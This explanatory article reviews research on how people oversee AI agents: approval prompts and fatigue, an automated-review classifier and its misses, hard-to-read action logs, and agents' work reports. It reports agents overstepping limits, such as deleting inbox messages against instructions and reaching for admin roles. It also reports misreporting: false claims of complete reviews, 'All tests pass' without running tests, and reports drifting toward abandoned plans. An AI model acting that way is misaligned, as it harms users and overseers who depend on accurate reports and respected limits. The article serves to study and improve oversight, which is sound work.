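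An approval prompt holds an action until the user answers, so the user can refuse it and also learns what the agent is about to do. Someone who reads "Send this message to the buyer?" and clicks "Allow" at least knows about the message. When Matt Robb chose "Allow Always" before his keyboard sale, he lost both the chance to refuse later messages and the notice that they were going out.

An approval prompt relies on the harness to block the action. Simply telling an agent to check first is weaker, because the model may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Even when the harness blocks the action, users have to read and understand the prompt to know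 what the agent is about to do.

### Habituation

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect called habituation. With agents, it leads to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to repeated prompts and accept them without examining them. Each harmless request makes the next one look harmless, and reading a prompt delays the work, while clicking takes a second. Studies of browser warnings and phone permission screens found similar inattention long before agents, but agents can ask much more often. According to Wang and colleagues, a single coding request, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts.

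In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 47.7 percent said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default (the answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

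Most respondents also said they looked more closely at some requests, such as those to write or delete files (76.6 percent) and unexpected ones (63.6 percent). But a dangerous request usually appears in the same dialog box as a harmless one, so users notice the difference only if they are already reading.

Fatigue does not explain every bad approval. In the August 2026 study of a simulated day, the assistant proposed 18 actions, including seven that nobody had requested. The participants came from outside the software industry, and the prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount. People who were asked to approve all 18 actions allowed 40 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group, which saw only ten prompts because an automated reviewer had cleared the rest, allowed 46 percent. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, at least in a study that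 took about eleven minutes.

Participants distinguished between the actions. Of the 34 people asked to approve every step, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were traveling. Many of them were probably reading the prompts and thought the uninvited action was helpful. They may also have been more lenient than they would be with their own money and messages. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

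### Commands and their effects

Users who read a prompt carefully can still approve an action they don't understand if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. Coding agents usually show a command before running it, but its effect depends on the files it uses. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, allows whatever code setup.py contains, and the prompt shows none of that code.

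*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval prompt from OpenAI's Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, changed the word and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future. A user who accepted that offer to get past a prompt they couldn't follow would have let Codex use a general-purpose editing tool from then on without asking.

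Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files or could do so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

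These numbers don't measure how often prompts fail, because the researchers started from cases in which something had gone wrong. Where a report of harm or an attack recorded the user's awareness, 83 percent of users had noticed at once, 10 percent had noticed later, and 8 percent had remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in that last group. The true share of harm that users miss is probably higher, because people who never notice damage have no reason to report it.

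### Anthropic's data on approvals

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

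If nearly all requests are harmless, even someone who reads every word will approve nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 97 percent does not prove carelessness. The rejected plans are better evidence that users can object when they have something readable. A plan describes the whole task in prose before the work starts, while an approval prompt covers one step and often consists of code.

But the two kinds of rejection mean different things. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists the option for refusing a plan as "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change. Many plan rejections may therefore be ordinary revisions by people who saw no danger. The gap between 39 and 3 percent shows that people engage with plans, but it probably overstates how much more vigilant they are about them.

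Anthropic reported that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

#### The planted command

To test whether people would catch a request they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

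Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers let through.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. The drop among testers is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was randomized, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

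Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue from the session can't explain most of those approvals. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts without reading them from their own work, some may not have understood the command, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

The study's most serious weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. People may read more carefully when a mistake would destroy a month of their work. The testers were also professionals doing a coding task, so the result does not directly apply to someone whose agent asks in plain English whether it may reply to a landlord. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The published comparison also omits how often the testers and the reviewer refused harmless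 commands, and a reviewer could score well on dangerous commands by blocking too much.

Anthropic's earlier tests partly address this last point. An earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The tester study's main result would hold even if the study had large errors. If testers had caught dangerous commands three times as often as they did, they would still have missed more than half.

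### Automated review by default

Anthropic responded by replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans started in this "auto mode". On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it beyond programmers to people who use Claude for other work.

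Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, which immediately runs actions that only read information or edit files inside the user's project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean toward blocking, and reasons at length only about actions flagged in that first step.

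The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't cause a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

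#### The case that it prevents more harm

Anthropic supplements the tester study, which is the strongest evidence for auto mode, with real sessions from May and June 2026. These came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety monitoring had already flagged them for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

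Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or the kind of work they did. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, not Claude Code use in general. But they are consistent with the tester study, and they come from sessions where real work was at stake.

Anthropic gives internal examples of what the classifier can catch. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, someone had asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

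In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that automated review would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to narrow agents' scope by running them without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

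Wang and colleagues had argued a few months earlier that people must stay involved in the decision, because instructions are often ambiguous and only the user knows some of the missing information. No model can work out from "sell my keyboard" whether the seller minds a stranger having his address. Part of their evidence was that none of the 21 products relied on a model to judge whether actions matched the user's intent. That evidence is out of date, since auto mode does roughly this and is now a default.

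Their point about missing information has held up better. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

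A user who had read the question could have settled that in a second, because users have information that the classifier lacks. They don't supply it when they click without reading. Auto mode is very likely safer for someone who approves almost everything unread. But Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who examines each request, and warns against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

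#### The notice that disappears

All these comparisons measure how well harmful actions are stopped, which is the first job of a prompt, but not how much users know about what their agents did. Auto mode reduces that knowledge even when every decision it makes is correct.

According to the documentation, Claude Code normally shows a notification when the classifier blocks an action and adds the action to a "Recently blocked" list. Actions that the classifier allows run without a prompt. The user can still find them in the session record, but is alerted only to the blocked ones.

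The classifier doesn't flag the actions it wrongly allows, which may be the ones users most need to hear about. In real use, the 116 dangerous commands it missed in the tester study would have run without asking the user. Some warnings also go to the agent instead of the user. If the classifier finds a problem in a subagent's finished work, it attaches a security warning to the report that the main agent reads. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which might have shown users where the task was heading.

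The 86 percent of testers who approved a dangerous command probably learned few details from the prompt, so removing prompts would lose little of that information. The study recorded only decisions, though, not what testers understood or remembered. Even a half-read prompt can give a user a rough idea that the agent is deleting files or writing to someone, and it keeps the agent from getting far ahead of them. Without prompts, an agent can work all night. Anthropic describes engineers at the robotics company Nuro whose research agents run in auto mode overnight and hand over finished changes for review in the morning.

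Muse users were already in a similar position in September. If Sentinel let the message with Robb's address through because of his standing permission, it followed his settings but gave him no reason to think about the keyboard that evening.

Claude Code also differs greatly from most Claude apps. Anthropic notes that the data in its August article applies only to Claude Code, although it says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. Programmers can often undo a bad edit because version control keeps the earlier text, but a message sent to a landlord can't be undone this way. Whether the message was a mistake also depends on what the user wanted to say.

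### What would have to replace the notice

Without routine prompts, users need another way to learn about important actions, and they need to know about the ones they can't undo beforehand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but they can do that only if they know such a change is coming, which they used to learn from the prompt.

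Claude Code users can write an "ask" rule to keep the approval prompt for chosen actions, even in auto mode. But they have to think of the action in advance, and the rule matches the command as written. They can instead tell Claude something like "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will then block deployments. The classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, though, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session to save space.

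A plan could notify users earlier and in a form that they evidently read. It describes what the agent intends to do, but not what it actually does. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the plan may be the last thing a user reads before the work is finished. To keep users informed, the agent would need to tell them whenever it departed from the plan in a way that mattered.

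The third possibility is to show users the effects of an agent's work after it finishes but before they become final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the result. The agent can't accept its own changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

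In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, but it stayed in a holding area where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

A list of changed files addresses the complaint about unreadable commands, because it shows what happened and comes from the file system instead of the agent. But people may not read the list any more carefully than they read prompts. A user who has clicked "Allow" fifty times in an afternoon may well click "commit" without reading it.

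Changes are harder to hold back outside the user's own files. The harness can keep an email in an outbox for a few minutes, and the August study suggests a similar countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead unless the user cancelled them. Neither delay would help a user who is asleep, and waiting causes problems when a buyer has asked for an address and is ready to leave.

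## Activity logs and why they are hard to check

Users who no longer approve each step can still read the action log, the harness's record of the agent's tool calls, to see what their agent did. But they can read a complete and accurate log and still not know what the agent did.

Suppose Maria, whose agent bought the coffee grinder, asks it to book a hotel for her cousin's wedding at under 200 dollars a night. She isn't sure she can get the time off work, but she doesn't think to mention it. An invented log of the errand might look like this:

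| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19:04:02 | calendar.search (query: "wedding") | 1 event |
| 19:04:05 | mail.search (query: "wedding hotel") | 7 messages |
| 19:04:09 | mail.read (id: 5f31) | ok |
| 19:04:21 | hotels.search (city: YUL, in: 06-12, out: 06-14) | 38 results |
| 19:04:33 | hotels.rates (property: 20718) | 4 rates |
| 19:04:41 | hotels.select (property: 20718, rate: ADV-NR) | ok |
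| 19:04:48 | hotels.guest (profile: default) | ok |
| 19:04:56 | payments.charge (amount: 35800, card: c_02) | succeeded |
| 19:04:58 | hotels.confirm (hold: 88213) | created |
| 19:05:03 | calendar.create (title: "Hotel") | ok |

Maria needs to notice the entry at 19:04:41. "ADV-NR" is the hotel's code for an advance rate with no refund, so if she can't get the time off, she loses 358 dollars.

### What a complete log leaves out

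The log records that the hotel's system accepted the rate, but not what that meant for Maria, and it lists the price in cents. Programmers choose such names and codes for other programmers, and most tools for reading logs are also made for them. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, describes execution logs as the richest information a user could get, but notes that most are meant for developers to use in debugging.

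Other companies hold the rest of the information. The cancellation terms are in the hotel's booking system, and the charge is in the card company's records. If the hotel emails Maria a deadline next week, this log won't include it. Google lets users link its agent to more than 50 outside apps, such as OpenTable and Instacart, so a few errands in one evening can leave records in many places. Links to the source don't always help. In an example from *HANSEL*, an agent sorts search results by price and filters them by location, but a user who follows its link may see the page without those settings.

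Maria could read ten entries, but a busy agent produces far more. OpenAI lets a user's event-triggered tasks, which start when something like a new email arrives, run up to 720 times a day in total. At ten entries per run, that would be 7,200 entries a day.

She would also have to find the important entry herself, because the harness writes every entry in the same form. Software could highlight unusual entries, but it would need information about what mattered to her. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of how well software can pick out what matters to a user, based on real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. A monitoring program receives the record without the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user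 wanted to keep. The test can only include decisions that a user eventually noticed, so it may leave out those that are hardest to notice.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people find an agent's errors. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. Its record, which the researchers call a trace, combines a list of steps with screenshots and the agent's explanations and summaries. The trace is easier to read than Maria's log, but the explanations can be wrong.

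In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people are likely to do other things while an agent works. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetizer task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

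In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

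Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays, each with the full trace still available:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written answer with links to supporting screenshots
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of assumptions the agent had made

Participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants took longest with the checklist, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half with the others.

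People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart displayed that process most prominently, which may be why it did worst. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one of them out badly. Maria's agent, for example, searched, compared prices and booked in the right order but chose a rate that didn't suit her.

### Confidence without accuracy

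For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted this. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

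| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper. With the new interface, people caught each error about 40 seconds faster, but they did not catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

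The change in confidence matters because doubt leads people to check further. With the ordinary trace, participants were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign of error. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases. If Maria feels uneasy about her booking, she might read the terms in the hotel's confirmation while she can still ask the hotel to change the rate. A row of green check marks could remove that unease even if no one had checked the terms. She might then also trust the agent with a more expensive trip.

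The check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's reasoning trace, so if the agent wrongly stated there that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green mark. A system that verified requirements independently might do better.

With so few participants, the results are imprecise. The effect on confidence in wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and there may have been no time saving at all. Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. They were also probably more careful than most people would be at home, since they were assigned to find errors.

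A smaller study, *AgentGUI* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done on two technical research tasks, and they got 93 percent right with a redesigned display and 80 percent with an existing dashboard. But they knew from the questions what to look for, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time. A better display helps someone who already has a question, but Maria has no reason to ask about a rate code.

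### What consumer agents let users see

Google and OpenAI both let users follow an agent's work, but their help pages describe records organized by task and conversation more than they describe detailed logs of the agent's actions.

Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, has a panel for each task thread. The panel lists completed, current and planned steps, along with the files the agent read or updated, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Users can also watch the remote browser and take it over. The document does not specify whether a "step" is one tool call or a summary of many. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once, and Google warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended.

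When Gemini works in the user's own Chrome browser, the record is in two places. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* directs users to Gemini Apps Activity for the conversation and to Chrome's history for the sites, which are marked with a Gemini icon. Venkat reports in *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that a new section of Chrome's history search separates pages Gemini visited in the background from those the user opened. This makes the agent's visits easier to find, but a list of pages doesn't show what the agent typed or clicked on them.

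Users can turn off Gemini's activity history, but Google still keeps their conversations for up to 72 hours without showing them on the activity page. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar and other Google services, so anyone who wants Gemini to handle their mail has to let Google keep a history.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, can use a cloud browser after the user has closed their computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation and to check the result and its sources. It doesn't mention a separate log of clicks and form entries, or a way to replay or export one. Work conversations in the cloud sync across devices, but OpenAI says local ones stay on the computer, so a user checking on a phone may not see everything.

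OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that recurring tasks have their own page, where users can review every run, and that users can also receive notifications on their phone or by email. The page may include a task the user never set up, because connecting a bank account can automatically create a weekly finances update. Personal data exports leave out scheduled tasks, but OpenAI includes them in the Compliance API, which gives enterprise customers records of their employees' use. An employer may therefore be able to extract a record that a private user can't.

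Turning off an agent does not always delete its history. If a user turns off Spark, Google deletes the data from the agent's remote browser but keeps the tasks and threads. OpenAI saves chats until the user deletes them. With its now-retired ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept screenshots and browsing history with each chat and erased them within 90 days of the user deleting the chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Deleting a chat does not undo what the agent did, so a purchase or sent email can remain after the record of it is gone.

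Google also plans to show activity across different companies' assistants. In May 2026, it announced that Android's Privacy Dashboard would list which AI assistants had been active and which apps they had used in the past 24 hours. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* reported no release date. Such a list could alert someone to an agent they had forgotten about, but Maria would learn only that her agent had used a hotel app, and she would have to look within a day.

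These help pages give no figures on how often consumers open the records. The closest evidence is about software developers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers, who described checking a few items and relying on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Consumers probably check less often, since they have less training and usually less at stake, but this is a guess.

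### The value of logs that users don't read

Even if almost nobody reads logs, they may be worth keeping for disputes and investigations. Robb, for example, needed the records of his keyboard sale only after he and Meta disagreed about what had gone wrong. An investigator starts with a question and can search the log for the answer, which avoids much of the difficulty a casual reader faces.

Researchers also use logs to find unexpected behavior. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a system for auditing agents that records every tool call, every change to files in the agent's workspace and the full text the model received before each step. A researcher can therefore see what information the agent had when it acted. The paper cites earlier work in which complete logs revealed unexpected behavior that overall test scores did not show.

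This is a good reason to keep logs, but keeping them doesn't ensure that users know what the agent did. Users have to suspect a problem before they investigate, and Maria won't suspect one until she tries to cancel, when it is too late to choose another rate. The company that made the agent may also control the log, even when the user's dispute is with that company. A signed record, or one held by someone else, would reduce the user's dependence on the company.

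A log detailed enough for a thorough investigation also creates a privacy risk. If a personal agent's log recorded everything the model read, as TRACE does, it would contain copies of private mail from the user's friends and family. Deleting the log sooner would protect them, but the user may still need it weeks after a booking, when a disputed charge appears on a card statement.

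## What agents leave out or misstate when they report their work

Users who don't read the action log rely on the agent's self-report, the message it writes when it finishes a task. Maria, whose agent booked a non-refundable hotel room, will probably read only two sentences about the booking.

### Omissions, false claims and lies

A self-report can mislead in several ways. An omission leaves out something the agent did or found. An overclaim reports work that the log shows the agent did not do. A report can also misstate the means, which is how the agent did the work, or the state of the world, which is how things stand now. Maria's booking could have produced any of these:

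| Problem | What the agent might write | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I booked a room for 358 dollars." | The rate allows no refund |
| Overclaim | "I checked the cancellation terms." | The agent never opened them |
| Misstated means | "I paid with your travel card." | It charged her everyday card |
| Misstated state of the world | "You can still cancel for free." | She would lose the whole amount |

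The log would expose the overclaim and the wrong card, but it might not show that the statement about cancelling was false, because the cancellation terms are in the hotel's booking system.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) study a common way that agents misstate how they did a task. An agent that can't open a required file may use a substitute from the web, or guess, and then present the result as if it came from the file. Xu and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it claims that the agent completed the task as required and the record doesn't support that claim. An agent that says it used a substitute passes this test, even though it didn't do what the user asked.

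None of these problems is necessarily a lie, though Maria loses the same 358 dollars either way. A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false and makes in order to deceive. A log can show that a statement is false, but not why the model produced it. Xu and colleagues therefore treat unfaithfulness as a mismatch between two records and make no claim about intent.

Every summary leaves things out, and Maria doesn't want to hear about all ten tool calls. An omission misleads her only when it hides a material fact, such as the refund terms.

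### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a September 2026 study from Texas Tech University, measured omission in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. The researchers had a language model split each final report into separate claims, and then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They calculated omission as follows:

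omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Suppose Maria's agent writes, "I searched for hotels, booked one and added it to your calendar." These claims match three of the ten log entries, so omission is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. If it instead writes, "I chose a non-refundable rate, charged your card and added the booking to your calendar," omission is also 0.7. The second report is far more useful to her, but the formula measures only the share of log entries left out, regardless of their importance.

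Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, reports were scored as omitting an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. Each claim in a report could match only one action, so a sentence like "I read all the configuration files" would get credit for one file. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, which means a typical report would be scored as omitting at least 93% of the actions in a typical session. The high average therefore reflects how short the reports are more than whether they mislead.

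The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored this list against the log, combining the share of listed actions that were real with the share of real actions that were listed. The average score was 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this low score is also explained by the reports' brevity, since someone who correctly listed six actions from a log of 59 would score only about 0.18.

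Agents left out about as much from their reports whether or not the work needed fixing. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Users therefore can't tell from a report's length whether the work has problems.

Thirty-two percent of the claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug. When the researchers checked some of the claims against the logs by hand, they found reported outcomes without the actions needed to produce them. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running a test. In another, the agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the log contained no such step.

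#### The measure that failed

The researchers also tried to measure how often claims were unsupported. They used simple rules to classify some claims and a language model to judge most of the others, and estimated that 35.3 percent were unsupported.

To check the model's judgments, the researchers examined 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had labeled 66 as supported, but the researchers found support for only 36. Agreement between the model and the researchers, corrected for chance, was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers published the 35.3 percent figure but rightly drew no conclusions from it.

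The same model had helped match claims to actions for the omission score. Its errors mostly favored the agents, so it probably made the reports look more complete than they were.

#### Drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. In the study, they abandoned 28 percent of the planned steps on average, and the researchers tested whether the final reports described the plan or what the agents had actually done.

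Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports doing all three, all of the report matches the plan, but only two-thirds matches the log. The researchers subtract the share that matches the log from the share that matches the plan, which gives 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did.

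Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work (the median score was zero). But the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan rather than the work (the correlation was 0.55). Where agents departed most, the reports were closer to the abandoned plan than to what the agents had done.

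This correlation comes partly from how the measure is defined. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log. The measure can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. The definition doesn't force reports to favor the plan even then, so some of the drift is probably real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

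Reports that drift toward the plan would be a particular problem for people who approve a plan and then let the agent work alone, because a report that matches the plan would look like confirmation that the agent had followed it.

### False claims of a complete review

OverclaimBench tests overclaiming directly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files in five tasks. The two document tasks were turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and checking mathematical proofs. The other three were a security audit, a review of computing infrastructure and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release.

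The researchers tested twelve models, with 20 runs per model on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Every set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once, so agents didn't need to skip any for lack of space. The researchers also told agents to explain how they had scoped their review, so agents had an obvious place to say they had left files out.

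The test of whether an agent had covered a file was very lenient. A file counted as "touched" if a tool call returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, so an agent could pass without reading most of the material. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of the lines.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files:

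| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | |
| Incomplete, and the report disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, with no mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it hides a gap in the agent's review or falsely claims the review was complete. The agent gave a misleading report in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs in the test.

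Models misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but in 66 percent it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41 percent of its incomplete runs and falsely claimed to have read everything in the other 59 percent. Counting only false claims would make Grok's reports look much more honest than they were.

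#### The planted defects

Smyth and colleagues hid one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, at 76.8 percent. Finding a defect depended largely on reading the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8 percent of the others. A false claim does its harm afterwards, because a user who believes that the agent read everything has little reason to look again, while one who knows that it skipped half the files can read them.

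Dividing the work among subagents did not fix the reports. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs and six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them generally made agents more likely to touch every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so these percentages don't measure how often agents overclaim in everyday work. The researchers also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The test is still strong evidence that agents overclaim when a job is long and tedious.

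### Errors in ordinary work reports

The best estimate for ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared a sample of 435 reports with the agents' records of their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent. One researcher made the judgments and another verified them.

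This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes mistakes such as naming the wrong cause of a bug. The reports come from the same collection of developer sessions that the Texas Tech researchers used, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

Yang and colleagues analyzed 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged an agent's report and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69 percent overstated how far the work had succeeded. The agent had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version.

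These errors are hard to catch because most of the report is accurate. A user who checked the 225 tests would find that they had passed, and might then trust the rest of the report.

Yang and colleagues also show how a small change in wording can make a report accurate. An agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for OpenCode, the program that would normally run it. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin froze on the next attempt. The researchers suggest describing the test that succeeded and then adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

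An agent could avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing, but users would then know less about what it did. If developers reward agents only for avoiding false statements, the agents may leave things out instead of overclaiming. In one case, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places and was wrong about one of them. A good correction would keep the six accurate items and flag the mistake.

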